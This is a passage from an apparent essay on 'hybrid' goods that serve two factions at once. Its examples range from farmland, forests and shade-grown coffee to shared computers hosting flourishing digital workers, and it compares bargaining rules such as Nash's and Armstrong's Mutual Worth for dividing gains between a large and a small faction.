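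Kremen, Fischer and others also object that producing more food doesn't mean hungry people will get it. Phalan agrees, pointing out that the United States has high maize yields but uses much of the crop for animal feed and fuel. He thinks access to food needs its own policies, such as secure land rights for smallholders, and that these can accompany either plan. This answers the objection to the model, but a government that gives large landowners money to intensify may still leave poor farmers worse off than one that supports small mixed farms.

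### Why identical stands of trees may need different uses

Specialising land use can be worthwhile even if all the land is the same. In *Efficient Multiple-Use Forestry May Require Land-Use Specialization*, Vincent and Binkley (1993) showed that managers who try to get both timber and amenities from every part of a forest may end up with the wrong amounts of each.

Vincent and Potts (2005), in *Nonlinearities, Biodiversity Conservation, and Sustainable Forest Management*, restate the argument with two identical stands of trees and a fixed amount of management effort. More effort lets a stand produce more timber and more wildlife, but it increases timber much more. Suppose that with equal effort, each stand could produce 10 units of timber, 10 units of wildlife, or about 7.1 units of each. If both stands produce the mix, together they yield about 14.1 units of each.

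Suppose the managers move effort from one stand to the other. The stand with more effort can produce up to 16 units of timber or 11 of wildlife, and the other up to 4 or 9, with the same kind of curved trade-off between the extremes. The first could produce 13 units of timber and 6.4 of wildlife, while the second produced 1.6 and 8.2. The forest's total would rise to about 14.6 of each. The stands started out identical, so neither had a natural advantage for timber or wildlife. The gain would disappear if extra effort soon stopped producing much extra timber.

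Fixed costs can have the same effect. Suppose it costs $1,000 to build a logging road into a stand of 20 trees, each tree sells for $100, and wildlife declines in proportion to the number of trees felled. Loggers who take ten trees from each of two stands earn $2,000 and spend it all on roads. If they take all 20 from one stand, they need only one road and make a profit of $1,000, with the same loss of wildlife.

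In the blissful and wise society, a fixed cost favoured combining the goods, because each mind needed perception and memory to produce either one. A logging road serves only timber, and loggers must build a new one for each stand they enter. Fixed costs therefore favour producing the goods together if both use the same equipment in one place, and separately if only one good needs the equipment and needs it anew in each place.

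Regulation can widen the advantage of specialising. In theory, rules on which trees loggers may cut and when could minimise the harm from each harvest. Many countries can't enforce such detailed rules and instead set a minimum trunk size and a fixed interval between harvests. Light logging then does more damage than necessary, which makes it more attractive to leave some stands unlogged.

These effects are not always large enough to matter. Vincent and Potts describe a model that Boscolo and Vincent built with data from a Malaysian rainforest. It measured biodiversity by how closely the forest's structure resembled old growth. Setting aside some stands would be clearly worthwhile only if people valued a unit on this index at more than about $1,274. A rough estimate of its value was $1,100, so specialising offered little advantage. That conclusion could change if people come to value rainforests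 more relative to timber.

Anyone dividing a forest must also decide how large the pieces should be. If species live in scattered clusters, many small reserves will protect more of them. But a population that is too small will die out, which favours fewer and larger reserves.

### Coffee that pays for trees

Shade-grown coffee is a hybrid good that shoppers can buy. Farmers grow it under a canopy of trees, where some forest wildlife can live. Kremen lists a Costa Rican study that compared shade farms with small farms that grew coffee in the open beside a block of forest. The farms with separate forest seemed better for birds. The study didn't compare profits, so it doesn't show whether farmers could afford to keep forest separate.

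Selling shade-grown coffee could reduce the total amount of forest people protect, even if growing it is good for birds. *Green Markets and Private Provision of Public Goods* (Kotchen 2006) models shoppers who can buy a private good, donate to a public one, or buy a product that provides some of each. A coffee drinker could buy ordinary coffee and give money to a rainforest charity, or buy shade-grown coffee. Shade-grown coffee is an impure public good, since only the buyer drinks it but everyone who cares about the forest benefits from the trees.

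Suppose Anna has $100 a year for coffee and forests. She values an extra dollar's worth of either about equally, and she spends $40 on coffee and donates $60 to protect forests. Then a shop starts selling shade-grown coffee. Each dollar she spends on it gives her as much enjoyment as 90 cents of ordinary coffee and protects as much forest as a 30-cent donation. Shade-grown coffee therefore passes the test for a hybrid, since 0.9 and 0.3 add up to 1.2.

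Anna could now have the same amount of coffee as before and protect more forest. But she also gives up less protection when she chooses more coffee. Each extra dollar's worth of coffee used to mean a dollar less in donations, whereas moving money from donations to shade-grown coffee means giving up only about 78 cents' worth of protection for each extra dollar's worth of coffee. So she spends the whole $100 on shade-grown coffee, which gives her $90 worth of coffee and $30 worth of protection. Her contribution to the forest has halved, although she prefers the new arrangement.

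If ten people make the same choice, they may all be worse off. Each gains $50 worth of coffee, but total protection falls from $600 to $300. Each values protection no matter who pays for it, so she loses far more from the donations the other nine no longer make than she gains in coffee. They would all have been better off if the shop had never sold the new coffee, but no one can improve matters much if she alone goes back to donating.

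A shopper who never donated has the opposite effect. If Ben switches his whole $100 from ordinary coffee to shade-grown, protection rises from nothing to $30. The outcome depends on how many buyers resemble Anna and how many resemble Ben, and on how willing donors are to accept more coffee in place of forest. In an earlier version of the paper, Kotchen (2003) also derives sufficient conditions for ruling out harm. He points out that the analysis applies beyond environmental goods, for example to socially responsible investments and businesses that raise money for charity.

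Shoppers also need to know what they are buying. The CEC, the environmental commission of Canada, Mexico and the United States, found that problems with classifying and labelling shade-grown coffee made its market harder to develop. A few tall trees over a coffee field and a dense, varied canopy can both provide shade but would have very different values of *b*.

### What carries over to other resources

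Any two parties with divisible resources can use the comparison between a curve and a straight line. They need to know how much of one good they lose as they produce more of the other, and they must compare plans that have the same total output. Otherwise a hybrid may look good only because the comparison leaves out what someone elsewhere has to produce to cover its shortfall.

The finding that most curves sag is much less general. Phalan attributes it to the needs of wild species, which farmers cannot change. Goods that people design from scratch may have more favourable curves than farmland because people can revise the design. An architect, for example, can redesign the concert room until the preservationist dislikes it less. The cacao farms are still a reason to check whether a compromise provides what each side values or only something easy to count.

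Land also divides less well than money. Half of a £10 million legacy restores half as many churches, but half of a forest may be too small to keep its large animals alive, and the effects of isolation may take centuries to appear. When one side's good needs a minimum area, half the land can be worth much less than half as much to that side as the whole. Using all the land for both goods could then be better, even if the results are mediocre.

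The farmland model treats food as a fixed requirement, so any land saved goes to wildlife. Two parties with linear views would have no fixed requirement, so they would have to bargain over the saved land. They would also need a way to enforce the bargain because, as the rebound shows, one side can easily take what the other was meant to receive.

Kotchen showed that when people contribute voluntarily to something they all benefit from, a new hybrid can lead them to cut back on what they were already giving. Two parties can avoid this by agreeing in advance how to use all their resources, because then neither can quietly withdraw its other contributions once the hybrid exists.

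## Computers that do one faction's work and host minds another values

People who build digital minds might be able to choose what those minds need and enjoy, whereas farmers can't change what a forest bird needs. Suppose two factions own equal shares of a very large computer. One wants computing output, such as designs, proofs and forecasts. The other wants flourishing digital minds, meaning conscious programs whose lives go well. Both views are linear. Here *a* is the yield in output and *b* is the yield in flourishing.

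The table compares four designs, with invented figures.

| Design | Output (*a*) | Flourishing (*b*) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve a fifth of the machine for happy minds | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Finish the work in the first tenth of the machine's life, then run happy minds | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Carry out the work and a happy mind in one physical process, if the second computation is free | 1 | 1 | 2 |
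| Have the work done by minds that flourish as they do it | 0.95 | 0.3 | 1.25 |

### Reserving part of the machine

If the factions reserve a fraction *h* of the computer for happy minds, the yields are 1 − *h* for work and *h* for happy minds, which always add up to 1. The factions are still splitting resources, even though they share a computer. Taking turns gives the same result, because no work gets done during the hours when the happy minds run.

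Sharing a building can still save money. Suppose two factions have a combined budget of 100, and any data centre costs 10 for its site and power connection, whatever its size. Two separate centres leave 40 for each faction's processors, while a shared centre leaves 45. The factions could get this saving by renting rooms from the same landlord, even if there were no use of the processors that both valued.

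Idle time is a better opportunity. If work arrives in bursts and leaves the processors idle a fifth of the time, happy minds could run in the gaps, and the yields would be 1 for the work and 0.2 for the happy minds. The gain would be smaller if electricity cost much more than hardware, because the factions could have spent the money for the happy minds' electricity on more computers.

### Expanding first and flourishing later

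The gaps could be very long if one faction eventually stops needing the resources. In 2012, Carl Shulman imagined two civilisations that start colonising an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people living rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and they produce little welfare and may even cause suffering.

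Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, even though the Locusts devote no resources to welfare. The Eudaimonians could also expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start creating happy lives.

The argument depends on a spacecraft being able to carry instructions for creating happy lives later with almost no loss of speed. Self-replicating probes, which build more probes wherever they land, are probably the fastest way to spread. Each probe needs an AI to guide it, astronomical records and a vast library of technology, perhaps many billions of gigabytes of data. The instructions might add a billionth to that data. The probe's fuel, shielding and factories could weigh far more than its data storage, so Shulman suggests that the instructions might slow it by only a trillionth. The Eudaimonians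 would then be a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts after 10 billion light years. Random differences, such as the spacing of stars, would matter much more.

The universe is expanding, so the two factions can reach only galaxies within some billions of light years, and the race ends long before such a small handicap matters. If there were unlimited room, the handicap would be decisive. Over a trillion trillion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a trillion light years behind, and the Locusts could surround them.

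Shulman also considered the resources that the race itself might use up, which the economist Robin Hanson calls "burning the cosmic commons". A civilisation might dismantle whole solar systems to build rockets with a 1 in 10 trillion chance of reaching the frontier. The Eudaimonians would do some of this at first, as long as it increased the resources that eventually went to happy lives. As the universe filled up, such efforts would achieve less and less, and the Eudaimonians would have no reason to use up the last places they reached.

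Two factions within one civilisation could adopt Shulman's plan as a hybrid good, although he was describing rivals. They would send out one kind of probe, which would expand first and create happy lives afterwards. If the expansion consumed a tenth of all resources, the yields would be almost 1 for expansion and about 0.9 for flourishing. If they divided the probes equally instead, each faction would get about half.

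The plan requires great patience, since the colonists must compete as hard as anyone and then stop. Engineers may find it easier to program patience into a probe than to find it in a person, but they must also keep the program intact for billions of years. Shulman pointed out that computers can compare copies and correct errors, so digital instructions should mutate far less than genes. However, minds that learn might still come to interpret the same instructions differently, which is closer to Tomasik's worry about lasting agreements.

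Colonists who had to defend every star might have no resources left for welfare. The distances between stars make attacks difficult, and a colony that feared an attack could use its resources quickly. But then it could not wait, perhaps for trillions of years, until the universe was colder and the same energy allowed more computation.

The probes might also suffer, for example if running out of fuel felt like starvation. Their total suffering would probably be small, because probes are mostly engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computing. Another criticism is that we shouldn't dictate values to beings who will live billions of years from now. We could program the probes to obey later orders sent from behind the frontier, but that would lose some of the protection against changing goals.

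The plan yields so much for both sides because the expansion faction doesn't need a galaxy once the frontier has passed it. The computer's two owners could do the same if the computing faction wanted the answer to one very long calculation, because the machine could run happy minds once the calculation was finished. If the faction instead wants as much output as possible for as long as the machine lasts, it can always use more computing time, so running happy minds later reduces its output just as reserving part of the machine for them would.

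### Two computations in one process

Two factions that both want the computer forever could still be fully satisfied if the same physical process did one faction's work and also carried out a second computation that produced happy minds. This assumes that any physical system that carries out the right computation has a mind. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that if this were true, minds would be everywhere.

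Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's argument. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B. A rock's exact physical state is always changing, partly because of radiation from outside, so Putnam assumes it never repeats. He divides the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stages, and labels the rock's states during the odd stages A and those during the even stages B. The rock has then gone through the sequence ABABABA. With other labels, the same rock carries out any other automaton that takes no input.

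Putnam concluded that having a mind can't consist in carrying out a computation. Someone could instead accept that rocks have minds. Neither conclusion would help the flourishing faction. If computation doesn't produce minds, a second computation adds nothing the faction values. If every object already hosts every possible mind, happy and miserable alike, the faction has no reason to prefer one use of the computer to another.

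Chalmers replies that the rock only happened to go through the right sequence. To implement an automaton, a system would have to go from A to B whenever it was in A, even if its surroundings were a little different. It would also have to follow the automaton's rules for states that never come up. A videotape of someone's life shows the right sequence of events, but it couldn't have responded to different events.

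Chalmers then shows that a weaker version of Putnam's argument still holds despite this reply. If an object contains a clock that reliably runs through a series of states and a dial that stays where it is set, its states can be labelled so that it meets both conditions for every automaton without inputs. He concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. Adding inputs isn't enough either, because an object that also records its inputs would count as any automaton with the same outward behaviour. If that object always outputs zero, it would count as one that checks whether each number is prime and then outputs zero regardless.

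Chalmers's solution is to require many separate parts. In a *combinatorial-state automaton*, each part occupies its own region of the physical system and changes in response to the others. Relabelling could fake this only if every part kept a record of all the others. With three parts, the records would triple in length at each step, becoming about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long after 100 steps. No real rock could store such records. Chalmers admits, though, that his definition still counts impossibly large fakes as implementations and needs another condition.

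The dispute has continued because it isn't obvious why an experience should depend on things that never happen. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker claim that any open physical system goes through the same series of states as a given program on one run, over a limited period. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) argues that if the program were conscious during that run, a simple digital counter with the right labels would have the same sensations. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle from Tim Maudlin. Blocking a connection that a brain or computer wasn't using would change what it would have done in other circumstances, and therefore which computation it was carrying out, but Maudlin doubts that this could change its experience. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) also notes that computation depends on such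 possibilities, while consciousness doesn't seem to.

Other recent work concerns which ways of labeling physical states as computational states should count. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), if any labeling is allowed, every neural network carries out every algorithm, given some minimal conditions. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) argues that a system computes only if it has a physical structure that can write information into it and read it out, which a thrown rock lacks. If that is right, a second computation would need its own reading and writing equipment, and so would use extra resources.

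Even on Chalmers's strict definition, one device can carry out more than one computation. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, describes a logic gate with two inputs that outputs more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, less than 2.5 if both are below 2.5, and something in between otherwise. If only voltages above 5 count as a 1, the gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it is an AND gate. If everything above 2.5 counts as a 1, it outputs 1 when either input is 1, so it is an OR gate. Shagrir thinks engineers could use such gates to build two complex automata, and perhaps two minds, into one machine, though he grants that this may be ineffective and very costly. He wants to cast doubt on the idea that computation is enough for a mind.

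The two computations also aren't independent, because any voltage that counts as a 1 on the strict reading also counts as a 1 on the loose reading. Shagrir describes another gate as XOR on the strict reading (1 if exactly one input is 1) and NAND on the loose reading (0 only if both are 1), but no gate can be both. If the inputs are 6 and 3 volts, XOR requires an output above 5 volts and NAND requires one below 2.5. Whenever a gate is NAND on one reading, its output on the other reading must be the same for all inputs. So although engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates alone, they couldn't use Shagrir's three voltage levels to build two unrelated circuits that way.

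A fourth level would remove this restriction, since each wire could then carry two separate bits. *Universal Mechanical Polycomputation in Granular Matter* (2023) describes something similar with vibration, in a material where a single grain acts as two NAND gates at once, each at its own frequency.

If a process can carry two independent computations, the computing faction could use both channels. Giving one to a happy mind halves that faction's output, so the yields are 0.5 and 0.5, the same as if the factions had split the machine. The same applies to Chalmers's example of one piece of matter with two minds, a powerful computer that runs two AI programs at once.

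A computer can host flourishing minds for one faction without doing less work for another only if the work can't use the capacity the minds need, or if the work itself requires running those minds. In the second case, the flourishing minds are the ones doing the work.

### Minds that flourish while they work

Suppose digital workers enjoy their work and lead fairly good lives, and looking after them reduces output by 5 percent. Suppose also that the hardware produces 30 percent as much flourishing as it would if it ran minds designed only to flourish. The yields are then 0.95 for work and 0.3 for flourishing, which add up to 1.25.

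Both factions would gain only from a mixture, as with the lopsided church conversions. If they gave about 61 percent of the machine to the workers and the rest to minds that only flourish, each faction would get about 15 percent more than it would from the split.

The workers don't need to flourish very efficiently. Because they reduce output by only 5 percent, any *b* above 0.05 passes the test. The design fails if minds built only to flourish could produce more than 20 times as much wellbeing as the workers do on the same hardware.

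### Whether the work needs minds

Calculators and databases do a lot of useful work without, as far as anyone can tell, feeling anything. If unconscious programs could do everything the computing faction wants, conscious workers would be worthwhile only if consciousness took little extra computing. If it increased the computing needed for each task by a quarter, output would fall to 0.8, and conscious workers would be worthwhile only if *b* were above 0.2.

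Some work, such as planning in unfamiliar situations, may require a conscious mind. The computing faction would then create minds even without cooperation, and the flourishing faction would get something from them. Suppose ordinary digital workers already gave it 0.2. Raising this to 0.3 would cover only an eighth of the distance from 0.2 to 1, and adding 0.125 to 0.95 gives 1.075, which barely passes. If ordinary workers suffered instead, at −0.3, raising them to 0.3 would cover 46 percent of the distance from −0.3 to 1, for a total of about 1.41. The factions therefore gain most from cooperating where careless design would produce miserable workers.

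The factions couldn't tell from a computer's output alone whether it hosted minds. Chalmers's prime-checking device behaves identically to one that always outputs zero, although the prime-checking device does much more inside. A giant table that listed a reply to every possible series of inputs could, in principle, match a person's behaviour, but Chalmers finds it troubling to think that the table would be as conscious as we are.

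### Whether work leaves room for the best experiences

A mind that checks bridge designs has to pay attention to bridges. If its wellbeing came only from its breaks, each hour of rest would take away an hour of work, and the yields would add up to 1 again. The arrangement therefore works only if the mind's life is good while it is working.

How good the worker's life could be depends on the flourishing faction's idea of a good life. Hedonists might prefer undifferentiated bliss that needs little thought, and new technology could produce such bliss with very few resources, as it did in the blissful and wise society. A specialised mind's wellbeing might then be more than 20 times the worker's, and the hedonists would do better with their own half of the computer. Someone who values understanding and achievement could count the work as part of the good life. For that person, *b* might be 0.6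 for minds that discover new mathematics, but probably much lower for minds that sort invoices.

### Whether happier workers produce less

Designers could make a worker feel better without reducing its output if they could change its feelings without changing its behaviour. In *reinforcement learning*, a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged in a task that never ends, even if all the rewards were negative before. (In a task the program can end early, the bonus might lead it to delay finishing.) David Pearce has proposed that living creatures could similarly respond to differences between good and better feelings without ever feeling bad. But nobody knows whether a negative reward is unpleasant for a program, so adding 10 might change the numbers without changing how the program feels.

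Experiments on people suggest that happiness raises productivity, which favours the hybrid. In *Happiness and productivity*, Oswald, Proto and Sgroi paid participants for each correct answer when adding numbers. They made randomly chosen participants happier, in one version by showing them a comedy film, and these participants were about 12 percent more productive. A further study found that people with a recent bereavement or illness in the family were less happy and less productive. This is weaker evidence of cause and effect, because grief can distract people in other ways.

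*Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?* (Bellet, De Neve and Ward, 2022) studied 1,793 telephone sales workers at British Telecom. The researchers couldn't assign moods at random, so they used the weather as a source of variation in mood. Workers were less happy in gloomy weeks, but the effect depended on how much of the outside they could see. The 11 call centres ranged from glass towers to warehouses with almost no windows. The company routed calls to workers regardless of where the callers lived, so bad weather at a call centre didn't mean bad weather for its customers.

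A one-point rise in weekly happiness on a scale from 0 to 10 led to about three more sales a week, or 12 percent of the average of 25. Happier workers made slightly more calls per hour and kept closer to their schedules, but most of the gain came from turning more calls into sales. They didn't work longer or take fewer breaks. The version published in *Management Science* in 2024 describes the effect more cautiously, as evidence of a positive impact.

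These results don't carry over easily to digital workers. Bellet and colleagues think that good moods improved workers' social and emotional skills. They found strong effects when workers sold bundles of products or persuaded customers to renew contracts, but negligible effects on routine order-taking. A program that checks bridge designs doesn't deal with customers. Evolution also linked mood to effort in humans, and engineers may build minds without that link.

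An employer who cares only about output would already have made workers happier wherever that raised output, so a second faction can add only happiness that comes at the expense of output. The agricultural economist John McInerney drew a curve in 2004 that shows this for farm animals. It starts with animals in the wild. Food, shelter and veterinary care improve both their welfare and their output, until welfare peaks. Crowding and selective breeding then raise output further but make the animals worse off, until their condition is so bad that output falls too. A farmer who wants the most output will go well past the point where welfare peaks.

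Starting from the point where output is highest, small changes in the workers' favour should reduce output very little, because a curve is nearly flat around its peak. Suppose that a change of size *x* reduces output to 1 − *x*² and raises the workers' flourishing from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.5*x*. With *x* at 0.1, flourishing rises to 0.25 and the computing faction loses 1 percent of its output. With *x* at 0.5, flourishing rises to 0.45, but the faction loses a quarter of its output.

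The cost of better housing determines *a* directly. Hens kept in barns or outdoors generally need more space and labour per egg than caged hens. If a better system raises the cost of an egg by a quarter, the same money buys 80 percent as many eggs, so *a* is 0.8.

Hens inherit their needs, but designers might create digital workers who need very little to be happy, which could make welfare much cheaper than on a farm. Breeders have also changed animals a great deal, though, and chickens bred to grow very fast produce cheap meat but often have trouble walking. If developers select digital minds only for output, they have no reason to expect those minds to have good lives.

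### A compromise over painful training

Tomasik imagines a company that trains its robots with a very effective learning algorithm that also causes them conscious suffering. Robot welfarists demand a ban. After a long fight in the legislature, the two sides agree that the company may use the algorithm only where it can show an ethics committee a clear need. The robots suffer much less, and the company keeps the method for its most important tasks. Tomasik compares this to disputes over animal testing.

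Suppose a tenth of the company's uses of the algorithm bring half the extra profit, and every use causes the same amount of suffering. If the committee allows only that tenth, the company keeps half of the profit it would lose under a ban, and the welfarists get 90 percent of the reduction in suffering they wanted. On a scale where 0 is each side's worst outcome and 1 is its best, the company scores 0.5 and the welfarists 0.9, for a total of 1.4.

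Most of this gain comes from giving up the least valuable uses first, as with the termites and elephants in the dispute over wild nature. No robot has to be both useful and happy. A hybrid would be a painless algorithm that trained robots almost as well, and the agreement gives the company some reason to look for one, because the company would then no longer have to persuade the committee. The committee's job would be hard because the company knows far more than anyone else about which tasks need the painful algorithm and would profit from exaggerating the need.

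### Minds that enjoy serving

Some people would object to the hybrid even if the workers were content. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* warns that people could design digital minds that never complain and genuinely enjoy kinds of servitude that might still be bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that societies often stopped mistreating groups because those groups protested and organised. Minds designed never to complain would not do this.

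In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza give the extreme example of Sun Probe, a conscious AI whose makers designed it to want to die on a scientific mission into the Sun. It goes gladly, but its makers seem to have wronged it by giving it so little regard for its own life. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that an AI with the moral status of a human should be able to appreciate its own worth and explore values other than the ones its designers chose. In *Against Willing Servitude* (2025), Adam Bales argues that designing AIs with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

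Steve Petersen defends such designs in *Designing People to Serve* (2012). People also get their deepest desires from evolution and upbringing rather than by choice, and we don't usually think this makes a life of satisfying them worthless. A mind that loves doing laundry may have a good life, and it would never have existed without that love, so it is hard to say whom the designer has made worse off. This defense is less convincing if the designer could have created a freer mind with the same resources. Unlike evolution, the computing faction also plans to profit from the mind's desires.

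How the objection affects the bargain depends on its form. If servitude merely makes a life less good, *b* might fall from 0.3 to 0.1, and the design would still pass. If a life's value is the product of several factors, including freedom, a life without freedom could be worth nothing, however pleasant it was. And if creating willing servants wrongs them, the flourishing faction may refuse to take part even when it would get more of what it values.

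Giving the workers a real chance to leave would meet part of the objection and might lower the combined yield only slightly. Suppose a tenth of them stop working, keep their share of the hardware and live as well as minds built only to flourish. Output falls from 0.95 to about 0.86 and flourishing rises from 0.3 to 0.37, so the combined yield falls from 1.25 to about 1.23. The computing faction would bear the loss and would want something in return. The chance to leave also means little if the designers have made sure no worker will ever want to take it.

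### What current models' reports can show

AI developers have begun to examine whether their models seem content. In May 2025, Anthropic published a welfare assessment alongside its model Claude Opus 4. When testers let the model choose among tasks or decline them, it generally accepted harmless tasks and avoided harmful ones. It also seemed distressed when users kept pressing for harmful content, and in August 2025 the company let it end persistently abusive conversations. Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 again included interviews, and the model occasionally expressed discomfort about being a product.

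The hybrid needs roughly a worker that likes most tasks and dislikes harmful ones, but these findings are weak evidence that such a worker exists. Models learn from human writing about feelings, so they can describe contentment or distress whether or not they have either. Developers also train them in how to talk about themselves. Eleos AI, an outside research group, interviewed Claude Opus 4 and found that what the model said about its own experience depended heavily on how the interviewers approached the subject.

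A model's choices are somewhat better evidence than its statements, because a model that avoids a task in many different settings at least has a stable tendency. But training a model to refuse harmful requests would produce the same tendency even if the model felt nothing. The flourishing faction should be most suspicious of cheerful reports from workers that the computing faction trained, since the computing faction benefits if its partner believes those reports.

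General doubt about machine consciousness does not change *b*, the ratio of the expected value of the workers' lives to that of the minds the flourishing faction would run on its own half of the computer. If there is only an even chance that any program can be conscious, both values are halved and *b* is still 0.3. Doubts that apply only to the workers do lower it. If the faction thinks there is an even chance that the workers would act content but feel nothing while its own minds flourished as intended, *b* falls to 0.15. If there is instead an even chance that the workers would be hiding misery worth −0.3, the good and bad possibilities cancel out, *b* falls to 0, and the faction would do better to keep its half of the machine.

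## A large faction and a small one bargaining over a shared design

The two owners of the computer held equal shares, but people who care about digital minds may be a small minority. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such a minority could bargain for much better digital lives if everyone else had to give up little in return. Tomasik suggests that many factions may want to run learning programs in which some parts suffer, and that people who want to reduce suffering could offer these factions stars and planets in exchange for using slightly less efficient programs that don't suffer.

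### What a small share can buy

Suppose the majority owns 99 percent of all resources and the minority owns 1 percent. Both views are linear, and each side's favourite use is worthless to the other. An unusually good design for digital workers yields 0.9 on each view. Without a deal, the majority gets 0.99 and the minority gets 0.01.

Now the minority hands over its whole share, and in return the majority puts a fraction *f* of all resources into the hybrid and uses the rest as it likes best. The majority gets (1 − *f*) + 0.9*f* = 1 − 0.1*f*, and the minority gets 0.9*f*. The majority does at least as well as before if *f* is at most 0.1. At *f* = 0.1, the minority gets 0.09, nine times the 0.01 it would otherwise have.

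The minority can gain so much because converting a unit of resources to the hybrid costs the majority only a tenth of a unit. One unit of the minority's resources therefore pays for ten conversions, each worth 0.9 to the minority. With other yields, one unit pays for 1/(1 − *a*) conversions, each worth *b*, so the most the minority can multiply its position by is

*b*/(1 − *a*).

This is more than 1 exactly when *a* + *b* is more than 1, so the test for whether a deal is possible hasn't changed. But two designs with the same total can be worth very different amounts to a small faction.

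| Yield to majority (*a*) | Yield to minority (*b*) | Largest multiplier | Most a 1 percent minority can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 6 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.4 | 0.014 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.2 |

The second and third designs both have yields that add up to 1.25, but the minority gains far more from the one that the majority hardly minds. The last design gives the minority only a fifth of what its favourite use would, yet it is the best of the four for a 1 percent minority, which can get everything converted to it. This supports Moorhouse and MacAskill's emphasis on keeping losses small. A small faction should look first for changes that take almost nothing from the majority, even if they fall well short of the faction's ideal.

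The formula holds only while the minority's share is at most 1 − *a*. Above that, the minority can convert all resources to the hybrid and still have something left to bargain with. If it owned 30 percent and both yields were 0.9, the most it could get would be about 0.92, which is about three times its share rather than nine. It would get this with 78 percent of resources in the hybrid and the rest in its own favourite use.

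### Dividing the gain

With 0.9 for each side, any *f* between about 0.011 and 0.1 leaves neither side worse off than without a deal. The majority takes the whole gain at the bottom of that range, and the minority takes it at the top. Tomasik points out that a simple model of bargaining doesn't determine where in the range the two sides will settle. Suppose each side names what it wants, and the deal fails if the demands are incompatible. If the demands exactly use up what is available, neither side has a reason to change its own, because asking for less would get it less and asking for more would ruin the deal.

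The *Nash bargaining solution*, named after the mathematician John Nash, picks one point. It starts from what each side would get without a deal, measures how much each gains from a proposed deal, and chooses the deal with the largest product of the two gains. Here the minority gains 0.9*f* − 0.01 and the majority gains 0.01 − 0.1*f*, so the rule maximises

(0.9*f* − 0.01)(0.01 − 0.1*f*).

This product is zero at both ends of the range and largest halfway between them, at an *f* of about 0.056. The minority then gets 0.05 and the majority about 0.994. Each side gains half as much as it would from the best deal the other would accept. Measuring one side's value in different units would multiply every product by the same number and leave this *f* unchanged, so nobody has to decide how a unit of the majority's value compares with a unit of the minority's.

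The minority ends up with five times what it had, while the majority gains less than half a percent, which it may find hardly worth negotiating for.

Tomasik applies the same rule to the deep ecologists and animal welfarists, supposing that the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning the race and the welfarists 20 percent. On his curved frontier, the best division he compares gives the welfarists 34 points instead of 20, and the ecologists 88 instead of 80. The weaker side again gains more, though its total is still much lower.

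Tomasik measures each side's power by its chance of winning if the two fought for everything. He doesn't think this is fair, but he sees no way around it. A faction that expects to grow may do better to wait before bargaining. With our hybrid, Nash's rule gives a small minority five times its share, so a faction that tripled its share to 3 percent would get 0.15. But growth is uncertain. Tomasik mentions that Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

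Tomasik also considers a simpler rule, which divides resources in proportion to power. If a faction that wants paperclips is twice as powerful as one that wants staples, two thirds of the resources go to paperclips. He then supposes that staples could have room for paperclips inside. The staple faction could offer to make these staples if it got more than a third of the resources. Suppose, for example, that a unit of resources spent on the new staples makes as many staples as before and half as many paperclips as a unit spent on paperclips alone. Nash's rule would then put half of all resources into the new staples and the rest into paperclips alone. Staple production would rise from 0.33 to 0.5 of its maximum, and paperclip production from 0.67 to 0.75. The staple faction would get more than its power alone would predict because it could offer the new design in exchange for resources.

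### The slug and the galaxy

Stuart Armstrong proposes a different rule in *Gains from trade*. He imagines a republic that spans a galaxy bargaining with a slug that may own one leaf. If we scaled each side's values from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best and added them up, a large part of the galaxy's production would go to leaves. Armstrong instead sets 0 at what each side gets without a deal and 1 at what it would get if it controlled all of the other's decisions, and both sides maximise the sum of the two scores. The republic could gain at most a leaf from that control while the slug could gain a galaxy, so even a tiny gain to the republic raises the sum a lot and the slug's gains barely raise it. Armstrong calls this the *Mutual Worth* solution because the scales depend on how much each side would value control of the other.

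In our example, the majority could gain at most 0.01 and the minority 0.99, so a unit of value counts 99 times as much for the majority. Converting a unit of resources to the hybrid reduces the majority's value by 0.1, which counts as 9.9, and raises the minority's by only 0.9. So the rule produces no hybrid and gives the minority's 1 percent to the majority, leaving the minority with nothing.

| Rule | *f* | Minority gets | Majority gets |
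|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | – | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Nash | 0.056 | 0.05 | 0.994 |
| Results in proportion to power | 0.011 | 0.0101 | 0.9989 |
| Mutual Worth | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mutual Worth, if neither side may lose | 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.9989 |

Readers of the essay found the same problem. Wei Dai imagined two people with linear values, one of whom owns slightly more than the other. The richer one gets everything, so a small shift in ownership could give everything to the other person instead. Another reader added that the richer person would then refuse a gift that benefited both of them but made her the poorer one. Armstrong agreed about the linear case, where a rule that maximises a sum nearly always picks one end of a straight frontier, but he thought most real frontiers would curve.

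Nonlinear values can give odd results too. In Wei Dai's other example, Alice and Bob own one unit each. Alice's values are linear, while Bob values anything beyond his first unit only a ninth as much and wants nothing beyond 1.9 units. Because Bob would gain little from controlling Alice, the rule multiplies his values by ten, and he gets 1.9 of the two units.

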